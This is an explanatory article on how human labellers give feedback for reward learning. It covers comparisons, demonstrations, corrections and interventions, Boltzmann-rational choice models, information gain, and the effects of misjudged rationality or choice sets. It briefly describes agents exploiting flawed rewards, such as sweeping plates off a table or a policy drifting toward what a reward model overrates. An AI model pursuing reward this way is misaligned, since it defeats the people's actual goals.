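# How labellers take part in reward learning by observing, producing or sharing control of behaviour

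## What are the three ways a labeller can take part in reward learning?

Reward learning trains artificial agents by having a program infer what people want from their feedback on behaviour, so nobody has to write down the goal in advance. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot controller, a game-playing program, a language model) tries actions and receives a number, the reward, which is higher when the agent does better. The agent adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect more reward. When people supply the information about the reward, researchers call the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is best known as a step in training chatbots, though many of its techniques come from robotics.

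A labeller, the person who gives the feedback, can watch behaviour and judge it, produce the behaviour, or share the work of producing it with the agent. The choice affects how much the agent can learn from an hour of the labeller's time. It also affects who can be a labeller, since many people who can see that a robot arm is moving badly could not steer it well themselves.

### The reward-learning loop

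Programmers turn to labellers because rewards are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear which function would work. A rough version can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent rewarded for every clear patch of table in its camera image can earn a high reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

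Having a person score every action an agent takes would require far too much human time, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and trained a reward model to score the rest. A reward model is a learned function that scores trajectories according to what the labeller wants. A trajectory is a stretch of behaviour, such as a robot's motion, a game episode or a written response.

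Their system runs in a loop. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system cuts clips of one or two seconds from the resulting trajectories and shows them to the labeller in pairs. The labeller marks one clip as better, calls the two equally good, or says they can't be compared, in which case the system drops the pair. The system then fits the reward model to all the answers so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The changed policy produces new trajectories for the labeller to judge. All these steps run at the same time. New answers matter because a policy in training drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting such weaknesses.

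Fitting a reward model to choices requires an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. If R(A) is the total reward of trajectory A and R(B) that of trajectory B, the probability that the labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

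Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The predicted probability that the labeller picks A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. With equal scores it would be 0.5, and with a gap of 2 it would be 0.88. The fitting step's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. In the second case, fitting tends to pull the two scores together or reverse their order.

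Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability of 0.73 as in the example. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their model's output to an average of zero. They liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. To allow for carelessness, they also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%, however large the gap in scores.

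### One task, three forms of involvement

In this loop the labeller only judges. A robot arm that has to carry a cup of coffee across a desk can illustrate the alternatives. The shortest path runs over the keyboard of an open laptop. The owner wants the arm to go round, but the robot has no information about this preference. Its reward model scores a path by adding up a few features, such as the distance from the laptop, the tilt of the cup and the length of the path, each multiplied by a weight. The robot has to learn the weights.

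In passive observation, the labeller judges behaviour that someone or something else produced. The robot displays two paths on a screen, one over the laptop and one around it, and the owner picks the second. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, built a working version for two robots, PR2, intended for household chores, and Baxter, intended for grocery checkout. A touch screen showed the robot's three top-ranked paths, and the user tapped the first one that improved on the top-ranked one. One preference the researchers had in mind was that a glass of water should stay upright and a safe distance from electronic devices.

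In active generation, the labeller produces the behaviour from which the reward model learns. The owner holds the arm and guides it from pick-up to set-down, producing a demonstration. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for weights under which the guided path scores at least as well as the other paths the arm could have taken from the same starting point. Guiding an arm is hard because the demonstrator has to get the configuration of the entire arm right at every moment, as well as the position of the hand, and each arm on Jain and colleagues' robots has seven joints. The researchers compare the problem to web search, where few people could name the best page for a query but almost anyone can click on the better results.

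In co-generative feedback, which lies between these two, the labeller and the agent both contribute to the behaviour. The robot proposes a path as a series of waypoints, positions that the arm will pass through in turn, and one of them is above the keyboard. The owner moves that waypoint to the side and leaves the others alone. On Baxter, Jain and colleagues used a mode in which the arm becomes almost weightless when somebody holds its wrist, so the user could push it into a better position. PR2 had no such mode, so its users dragged the waypoint on a screen. The learning algorithm requires only that the new path be somewhat better, on average, than the robot's proposal, not that it be the best one.

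The labeller can also step in while the arm is moving. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) treated a push on the arm as evidence about the weights. Their running example is a robot carrying a coffee mug down to a table. Earlier controllers treated a push as a disturbance, so the arm gave way and then returned to its old plan as soon as the person let go. Losey and colleagues' robot revised its weights at once and carried out the rest of the task differently. Because it learned a reward rather than a path, a correction could also apply elsewhere. If someone pushed the arm closer to one table, it would keep closer to a second table too.

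### Where the classification comes from

The underlying framework comes from *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), which presents software for collecting many kinds of feedback through a single interface. The framework sorts feedback along six dimensions. One separates feedback on behaviour the labeller observed from feedback that contains behaviour the labeller generated, such as a demonstration or a desired end state. The other five are the length of the behaviour, whether the judgement is absolute or relative, whether it concerns particular instances or general features, what the labeller intends, and whether the labeller expresses it deliberately or unintentionally, for instance through a glance. The split between observed and generated behaviour also had a statistical motive. Observed behaviour usually comes from the agent's policy and generated behaviour does not, so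 Metz and colleagues advised designers to treat the two differently.

The owner who moves one waypoint has no obvious place in a two-way split, because they have both watched a path and made part of a new one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2025) kept the framework, called this dimension "involvement" and added the co-generative category. The table places six common types of feedback in the survey's scheme.

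| Type of feedback | What the labeller does in the cup task | Form of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two paths | Passive observation |
| Critique | Marks a single path as good or bad | Passive observation |
| Demonstration | Guides the arm through the whole path | Active generation |
| Feature trace | Guides the arm steadily away from the laptop, to show what "distance from the laptop" means | Active generation |
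| Correction | Moves a bad waypoint in a path the robot has already proposed or completed | Co-generative |
| Intervention | Takes over the arm, or pushes it, while it is moving | Co-generative |

Feature traces are unusual because the labeller produces behaviour without recommending it. The trace teaches the system to measure a feature, but the system still needs other feedback to learn whether more of that feature is good or bad. After a correction, the learner has both the original path and the improved one, whereas after an intervention it can only estimate how the original would have ended. For this reason, Kaufmann and colleagues count the pushes in the coffee-mug work as interventions, although Losey and colleagues call them corrections.

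Kaufmann and colleagues also rank the three forms by how much effort they require from labellers. They write that passive observation requires the least, and labellers need not be able to perform the task, but it often provides less dense information than active feedback. They place co-generative feedback between the two. They use this ranking to explain why reward models are commonly trained first on actively generated behaviour, even very poor behaviour, and then refined with passive judgements.

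These are empirical claims, but the passage cites no measurements of effort or information to support them. The argument about effort is based on skill, which is only one of the demands on a labeller. Comparing two long recordings may require no skill and still take longer than guiding a robot arm for ten seconds.

A mathematical result contradicts the claim about information, at least on one reading. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards further than demonstrations or corrections do. A demonstration of the cup task shows only that the guided path is at least as good as other paths from the same starting point, and a correction also relates two paths with a common start, whereas a comparison can relate any two paths. However, the proof concerns everything that comparisons could jointly establish,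 and a labeller with an hour will answer only a small fraction of them. The proof doesn't show whether one comparison is more or less informative than one demonstration.

### Feedback that fits the scheme badly

An emergency stop is a button that halts the robot. Kaufmann and colleagues introduce it as "an active type of feedback", but they also describe the labeller as passively observing, and their table lists it under observed behaviour. Both descriptions are partly right. The owner who presses the button as the cup nears the laptop doesn't show the robot a better path, so the stop resembles a harsh critique. But the stop also changes what the arm does next, and a learner can treat it as a choice of standing still over carrying on.

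Corrections raise a different difficulty. When a labeller moves a waypoint, the learner can treat the new path as a demonstration, or it can record a comparison in which the new path beats the old one. The form of involvement describes what the labeller does but doesn't determine how the learner models the feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) goes further and models ratings, comparisons and demonstrations as choices from a set of options.

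Metz, Lindner and colleagues, who proposed the original framework, later classified feedback differently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions, two of which cover much of what "involvement" covers. The first, engagement, is whether the labeller volunteers the feedback (proactive) or the system requests it (reactive). The second is whether the feedback concerns behaviour the labeller has observed or has to imagine (hypothetical). A requested comparison of two paths is reactive and observed, while the paper classifies a demonstration as proactive and hypothetical.

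Who starts the exchange matters in practice, although the three forms do not distinguish between cases on this basis. An owner who presses a thumbs-down button unprompted and an owner who answers a query are both passive observers, but only the first chooses which moment to comment on. If that owner then stays silent for the rest of the day, the learner has some reason to interpret the silence as approval, which it would not have if the owner commented only when asked.

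Under these definitions, the emergency stop is no longer hard to classify, since the person acts unasked and responds to behaviour they can see. Corrections are now the harder case. Metz and colleagues (2024) list them as feedback on observed behaviour, but they also write that a person who gives one has to imagine a hypothetical sequence of actions. The owner at the desk does both, looking at one path while thinking of another. The scheme with a co-generative category at least has a name for this mixture, and it is more useful for studying what labellers do.

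### Other meanings of "active" and "co-active"

In active learning, the learner rather than the labeller chooses which question to ask next. This is independent of active generation. Christiano and colleagues used active learning with labellers who only watched. They trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. A learner could also choose the starting position for a demonstration, which would combine active learning with active generation.

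"Co-active" is also used inconsistently. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean that people and an AI system divide the labelling between them. A language model writes several answers to each question, and the program pairs the most common answer with the least common, provisionally labelling the common one as better. Where the answers mostly agree, the program generally keeps this label. It sends human labellers some of the pairs from questions where the answers vary widely, and some from questions where the answers agree but the question looks unlike those the model has already got right. The labellers don't help write the answers, so their part is passive observation.

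Jain and colleagues use "coactive" in an older sense, for any exchange in which the system proposes something and the user returns something slightly better. This covers both moving a waypoint and tapping a better path on the touch screen, although only the user who moves a waypoint helps to make the path.

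## How much information does one piece of feedback carry?

A demonstration seems more informative than a comparison because it rules out more alternatives. A labeller who guides a robot arm around a laptop has passed over every other path the arm could have taken, while a labeller who chooses the better of two paths has passed over only one. This argument assumes that people guide the arm roughly where they want it to go, and that the other paths were open to them. Testing it requires a model that covers every type of feedback and a unit for comparing them.

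### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a model that much later work has adopted. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice in which the labeller tends to pick the option with the higher reward. The choice set contains the options the learner assumes the labeller chose from. A grounding function maps each option to a trajectory, because a reward model can score only trajectories. In a comparison, the options are already trajectories, so this step changes nothing. For an emergency stop, the function maps pressing the button to the path so far followed by standing still.

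If C is the choice set, r the reward and ψ(c) the trajectory that option c stands for, the probability that the labeller picks c is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the labeller picks higher-reward options. At β = 0, the labeller is equally likely to pick any option. With two options and β = 1, the rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the labeller has a 0.73 probability of preferring a trajectory that scores one point more than the other. At β = 3 that probability is 0.95, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

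Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann rule as the one that assumes least about people's mistakes. Many patterns of choice would fall short of the best available reward by the same average amount, and the Boltzmann rule is the most random of them. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

The types of feedback differ mainly in their choice sets. For the arm with the coffee cup, they are as follows.

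| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on the screen | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path along which the owner could have guided the arm | The path itself |
| Correction | Every displacement the owner could have given the arm at that moment | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |

The learner begins with a prior, a probability for each possible reward, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

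$$P(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r, C)\, P(r)$$

The learner raises the probability of rewards that made the labeller's choice likely and lowers the probability of the others. If the labeller gives several pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities. Each piece can have its own choice set and β.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the effect of the choice set with a robot that crosses a small grid to a goal and may walk over a rug on the way. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal can show that the rug is bad, but it gives no evidence about the goal. A demonstration does, because the person could have stopped somewhere else. A correction resembles a demonstration, except that every altered route still ends at the goal, so it gives no evidence about the goal either.

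Researchers partly decide what the choice set contains. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, model a demonstration as a series of choices among the moves available at each step, because a person whose moves don't always have the intended effect can't select a whole path in advance. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reduces the set to two options, pairing each demonstration with a stretch of random behaviour and labelling the demonstration as preferred.

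### Information gain and its upper limit

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and four equally likely rewards have an entropy of two bits. Information gain is how much one piece of feedback is expected to reduce the entropy of the learner's belief about the reward, averaged over the answers the labeller might give.

Ghosal and colleagues derive an equivalent form that is easier to compute, since it uses only the prior and the choice probabilities. In terms of entropy, written H, it is

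$$\text{information gain} = H(c) - H(c \mid r)$$

H(c) is the uncertainty about the labeller's answer before they give it. H(c | r) is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the reward were known. It reflects the labeller's inconsistency and can't be negative, so the gain, H(c) − H(c | r), can't exceed H(c). With n options, H(c) is highest when all are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ n. One piece of feedback therefore carries at most log₂ n bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 1.58 for three and 6.64 for a hundred. It also can't carry more than the learner's initial uncertainty about the reward.

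A large choice set raises this limit but doesn't guarantee a large information gain. For example, a labeller who chooses at random from a hundred options provides no information.

### A worked example with two weights

Suppose the robot's paths differ in two features, clearance from the laptop and speed. The reward of a path is its clearance times the clearance weight plus its speed times the speed weight. Each weight is +1 if the owner wants more of the feature and −1 if the owner wants less. The four combinations of weights are equally likely, so the robot has two bits to learn. The robot can follow 100 paths. Four are extreme, with clearance and speed each at +1 or −1, and the other 96 are middling, with both at 0.

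For the comparison, the robot shows a wide, fast path (1, 1) and a close, fast path (−1, 1). The paths are equally fast, so only clearance affects the difference in reward, which is 2. The clearance weight determines which path has the higher reward. At β = 1, the owner picks the path they actually prefer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Before the owner answers, each path is equally likely to be chosen, so the answer carries one bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew the weights would still have 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so it provides 0.47 bits of information, all about the clearance weight.

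For the correction, the robot proposes the close, fast path, and the owner can leave it alone, move it away from the laptop or slow it down. If the owner wants both clearance and speed, these options have rewards of 0, 2 and −2, and the owner picks them with probabilities 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02. Averaging over this and the other three combinations gives probabilities of 0.27 for leaving the path alone and 0.36 for each change. The entropy of the owner's choice is 1.57 bits, of which 0.88 would remain if the weights were known, so the information gain is 0.69 bits.

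In the demonstration, the owner can guide the arm along any of the 100 paths. Whatever the weights, one path has a reward of 2, one has −2 and 98 have 0. At β = 1, the best path is 7.4 times as likely as any single path with zero reward, but there are 98 of those, so the owner demonstrates the best path only 7% of the time. 91% of the time, the owner demonstrates a middling path, which is equally likely under all four combinations and so leaves the robot's belief unchanged. On average, the demonstration provides 0.09 bits of information.

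| β | Comparison (bits) | Correction (bits) | Demonstration (bits) | Share of demonstrations that follow a middling path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.17 | 0.65 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.58 | 19% |
| No limit | 1 | 1.31 | 2 | 0% |

Demonstrations carry more information than comparisons once β exceeds about 2.3. They do better when the labeller is reliable because they cover both features at once, but the 96 middling paths make them less informative at low β. Without those paths, a demonstration at β = 1 would carry 0.95 bits, twice as much as the comparison.

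Even a perfectly reliable correction carries less than its maximum of 1.58 bits. If the owner wants a wide, slow path and the robot's proposal is wrong in both width and speed, the two available changes are equally good. The owner has to pick one arbitrarily, so the robot can't tell whether the owner wanted only that change or both.

The information gained also depends on which question the robot asks. The gain from comparing the wide, fast path with the close, slow one approaches only half a bit, because an owner with mixed wishes finds the two equally good. Comparing two middling paths provides no information.

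### The crossover in simulated gridworlds

Ghosal and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a less artificial setting. An agent moved over a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours towards a goal in the corner, and the unknown reward assigned a value to each colour. One move in ten was subject to random noise. The learner kept a probability for each of 1,000 candidate rewards. A simulated labeller could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or choose where the agent should stop on a planned route.

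Ghosal and colleagues gave the labeller the same β for all three types of feedback and measured the information gain of the best available question of each type. At high β, demonstrations carried the most information. At low β, comparisons carried more than demonstrations. They describe this as surprising because a demonstration is a choice among many more options than a comparison.

They explain the result with a small constructed problem, in which the crossover falls at a β of about 1. The reward can vary along several directions, each with a few extreme options and many cautious ones. An unreliable demonstrator often lands on a cautious option, which is weak evidence. A comparison can instead present two extremes, but it covers only one direction, which may not matter to this labeller. If only one direction is in doubt, comparisons are better at every β. With several, the outcome depends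 on whether asking about the wrong direction loses more information than the demonstrator's inconsistency does.

These simulations weaken the claim that producing behaviour gives the learner the most information, since they do not treat demonstrations as less reliable than other feedback. In practice, giving a demonstration is often harder than answering a comparison, which would lower the demonstration's β further.

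### What a wrong β does to learning

A learner has to assume some value of β before it can interpret feedback. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work usually left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every type of feedback. In simulations, they measured regret, which is the reward an agent loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Assuming β = 1 led to high regret when the labeller was much less reliable than that value implies, but raised regret very little when the labeller was more reliable.

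The two-weight example shows why overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose the owner's true β is 1, so 12% of their comparisons favour the wrong path. After one such slip, a robot that assumes β = 3 will assign 99.8% probability to the wrong clearance weight. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 will assign it only 73%, which later answers can correct more easily.

Ghosal and colleagues support this with three short proofs. If the labeller never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes, so a low value doesn't harm the best estimate. Raising the assumed β concentrates the learner's belief on fewer rewards. And if the labeller picks an inferior option, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming a low β therefore makes the learner cautious, instead of confident in mistakes.

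*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also supports this. It trained its algorithm on experts of varying reliability, using a range of assumed reliability values. When demonstrations were scarce, the algorithm did best when the expert was assumed to be less reliable than they really were. Over all the tests, slightly underestimating reliability worked better than overestimating it.

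Another line of work seems to imply that errors in β hardly matter. The choice formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that behaviour alone therefore can't distinguish a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from an erratic one playing for high stakes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that if experts follow the Boltzmann rule with a finite β, assuming the wrong β only rescales the learned reward, provided the rescaled reward stays within the size the learner allows. This rescaling doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that maximises the reward.

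The two findings are compatible because Ghosal and colleagues' learner couldn't rescale the reward. The candidates all had the same overall size, just as the weights in the worked example can only be +1 or −1. A learner that combines several types of feedback is also constrained, since one reward scale has to fit all of them. If it assumes the same β for careful comparisons and clumsy demonstrations, no single rescaling can correct for both.

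### Estimating β from a known reward

Calibration removes the ambiguity between β and the size of the reward. Ghosal and colleagues tell the labeller what the reward is, ask them to give feedback as if that reward were their own, and find the β that makes the feedback most probable. In the simulations, five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05. Learners given the fitted β did nearly as well as those given the true value.

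People also make systematic errors that no value of β describes exactly. The researchers therefore simulated labellers who were short-sighted, who attended mainly to the most intense moment of a route, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. When a labeller had both of the first two, average regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases, on a scale where 1 is no better than random behaviour. In some of the optimistic settings, the labeller's behaviour fitted all the candidate rewards about equally badly, so the learner had no basis for identifying the true one.

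Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then took part in a study on the same kind of grid. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, while the screen showed the value of every colour. To make demonstrating hard, the researchers had the grid advance six steps a second, and the agent kept moving in its last direction if the participant pressed no key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time, a drawing of both routes and a count of each route's steps on each colour.

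To test each reward, the researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four rewards and compared the result with using the default β of 1. Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), because people answered those almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

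The study shows that one person's β can differ between types of feedback and that a learner can benefit from knowing this. It doesn't show how reliable demonstrations are with an ordinary interface. The comparisons also came after all 25 demonstrations, when participants had had more practice with the grid. Participants could read the reward they were following off the screen, whereas someone who wants a cup carried nicely has no such table to consult. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting a person to adopt a known reward may be difficult outside the laboratory.

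Underestimating β also causes problems when the learner chooses the questions. In one simulation, the labeller was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued comparisons when deciding what to ask, so using the right β to choose questions mattered a great deal. When the default was too high for every feedback type and demonstrations were the most reliable, the β used to interpret the answers mattered more than the β used to choose questions. The advice to err on the low side is therefore safest when the learner is interpreting feedback it already has.

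### One β for each type, person or question

Some methods now explicitly give each type of feedback its own β. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a single reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, using a separate probability formula for each. It also tests what happens when the simulated labeller is noisier than the formulas assume. The scores below are from a gridworld with a cliff, where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to a policy trained on the true reward.

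| Feedback used | Assumed noise correct | Comparisons noisier than assumed | Demonstrations noisier than assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 59 | 47 | – |
| Demonstrations only | 80 | – | 15 |
| All four types | 100 | 90 | 38 |

When all four types of feedback were combined, the other evidence largely made up for misjudged comparisons, ratings and stops, but not for misjudged demonstrations. The labeller had given one demonstration alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, so misreading a single trajectory reduced performance by more than half. All the feedback in these tests was simulated.

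*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* reports a different ranking. As its simulated feedback became noisier, correlation with the true reward fell more for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons than for those learned from demonstrations. A likely reason is that its choice set only requires a demonstration to beat random behaviour, which a slightly clumsy one still does, whereas Baur and colleagues treat every move as a choice among all the alternatives. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so neither ranking establishes how sensitive demonstrations are to noise in general. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* calls for studies with people to find realistic noise levels for each feedback type.

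β may vary even when one person gives one type of feedback. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that people attend to some features and neglect others when they demonstrate unprompted, so it gives each feature its own β. When the robot asks for a new demonstration that attends to a particular feature, the method uses a different set of β values for that demonstration but keeps the underlying reward the same. For language models, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β across comparisons according to how reliable each answer is likely to be, so a comparison that probably reflects a bias has less influence on the reward model.

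### Options the labeller never had

The choice set can also be wrong. A comparison has a known choice set because the learner displayed the options, but for a demonstration or a correction the learner has to estimate what else the labeller could have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a bad estimate can lead to a worse reward.

In the two-weight example, suppose the owner wants clearance and speed, but the joystick can produce only the two paths close to the laptop. The owner chooses the fast one. If the robot knows about the joystick's limits, it concludes that the owner likes speed and learns nothing about clearance. If it assumes that all 100 paths were available, with β = 3, it becomes 99.5% sure that the owner likes speed and wants the arm close to the laptop.

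A person's attention may also limit how much a robot can learn from their feedback. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

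Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four gridworlds with patches of lava. The simulated person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, and the learner interpreted it as if it had been chosen from a different set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the true set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Learner's assumed choice set | Could the person give the best demonstration in either set? | Mean regret |
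|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change the agent's behaviour. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In such cases the person's demonstration can be the worst option in the learner's assumed set. For example, a person might have only two routes available, both bad, and pick the one with slightly less lava. If every alternative in the learner's assumed set is shorter and has less lava, the learner infers that the person prefers long routes and lava, when the person actually wants to avoid both.

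Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes partial overlap less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a user who wants a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't steer the arm well enough to avoid spilling most of the coffee. If the robot assumes the user could have demonstrated anything, it learns that the user wants the coffee spilled.

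Their proofs concern a person who always picks the best available option. That option is still the best in any smaller set that contains it, so a learner that underestimates the choice set never rules out the true reward. At worst, it assumes the person had no alternative and learns nothing. A learner that overestimates the set may include an option better than any the person had, and so rule out the true reward and become certain of a wrong one.

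People try to give good demonstrations, so the robot can't rely on them to reveal their limits. With two options and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's method generates alternatives that the person could plausibly have produced, either by adding small errors to the demonstration or by simulating fewer or less varied joystick commands. If these alternatives would spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

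They tested this with ten students who steered a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. In each of three tasks, the set-up prevented a good demonstration, for instance by making the cup tilt whenever the arm moved sideways. The method recovered the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it.

The disagreement is mostly about which situation to expect. Freedman and colleagues' advice works when the labeller could have given the best demonstration, but in their results too large a set did harm when the labeller couldn't. Jonnavittula and Losey built their tasks around the second situation. Assuming the smaller set is safer for people working with a limited interface or a physical disability, although generating suitable alternatives takes tuning that may differ between tasks.

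Interfaces that limit how a demonstrator can move a robot are still common. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a joystick that moves an arm only in a flat plane, although the arm can move more freely. The paper's method uses the demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed in each state, and rewards progress rather than the demonstrator's movements. The robot can then take a more direct route than the joystick allowed, and it completed tasks faster than robots trained by common imitation methods.

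## What can a reward model learn from people who only watch and judge?

A labeller who only watches needs no skill at the task, and the learner knows which options the labeller chose between. But each answer is brief, and the learner has to work out which part of the behaviour the answer was about.

### From one answer to many rewards

The reward model in Christiano and colleagues' system scores every moment of a clip separately, and the clip's total, R, is the sum of those scores. The totals go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the fitting step looks for the scores that minimise

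$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \Big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

The sum runs over all the comparisons collected so far. The labels μ_A and μ_B are 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other, or 0.5 each if the labeller calls the clips equally good. A tie is also evidence about the rewards. If the model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, a tie adds 0.81 to the loss, whereas equal totals would add 0.69, the minimum for a tie.

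Suppose instead that the labeller picks B, to which the model gave a probability of 0.27. The loss then rises with A's total at a rate of 0.73 and falls with B's total at the same rate. Because each total is an unweighted sum, training pushes the predicted reward down equally at every moment in A and up equally at every moment in B. If the labeller had picked A, the pushes would have been weaker (0.27) and in the opposite directions.

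In the Atari games, each clip had 25 time steps, so one answer comparing two clips affected 50 scores without showing which moments mattered. The model can learn that only from many clips. If labellers repeatedly prefer otherwise similar clips to those in which the paddle misses the ball, the model learns to give the miss a low score.

Christiano and colleagues found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional growth held.

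### How much labelling the 2017 experiments needed

Contractors took three to five seconds on the average comparison, and each experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of labelling.

| Task | Comparisons by people |
|---|---|
| Each of eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 |
| Each of seven Atari games | 5,500 |
| Backflips by a one-legged simulated robot | 900, in under an hour |
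| A two-legged simulated robot running on one leg | 800, in under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 |

On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers were 50% to 100% as efficient as those of a simulated labeller that never erred. On one task they were better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the four-legged robot stood upright. Results on Atari were more mixed. In Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained with human feedback never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

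For the standard tasks, contractors received written guidance on what counted as good behaviour, such as moving to the right, with height as a tie-breaker. These runs therefore show that a reward model can learn an already known goal from a person's judgements. Each result with human feedback on these tasks came from a single run. The last three rows of the table are closer to the intended use, since nobody had a reward function for a backflip, but there the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

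The method was cheap even then. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day's computing on an Atari game.

### Critiques, rankings and sketches

Instead of comparing two clips, a labeller can give a binary critique, marking a single clip as good or bad. This halves the viewing, but the label depends on the labeller's unknown standard, which cancels out when two clips are compared. A simple model represents this standard as a threshold that replaces the second clip's total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. A clip with a total reward of 2 then has a 73% chance of being called good if the labeller's threshold is 1, and a 27% chance if it is 3.

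Labellers may raise their threshold for praise as the agent improves. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two early systems that interpreted feedback differently. TAMER treated a person's signal as an estimate of an action's long-run value, while COACH treated it as a judgement of the action relative to what the agent's current policy would achieve. Under the second interpretation, praise for a competent move should fade once the agent makes it routinely. The same ambiguity affects any reward model trained on critiques.

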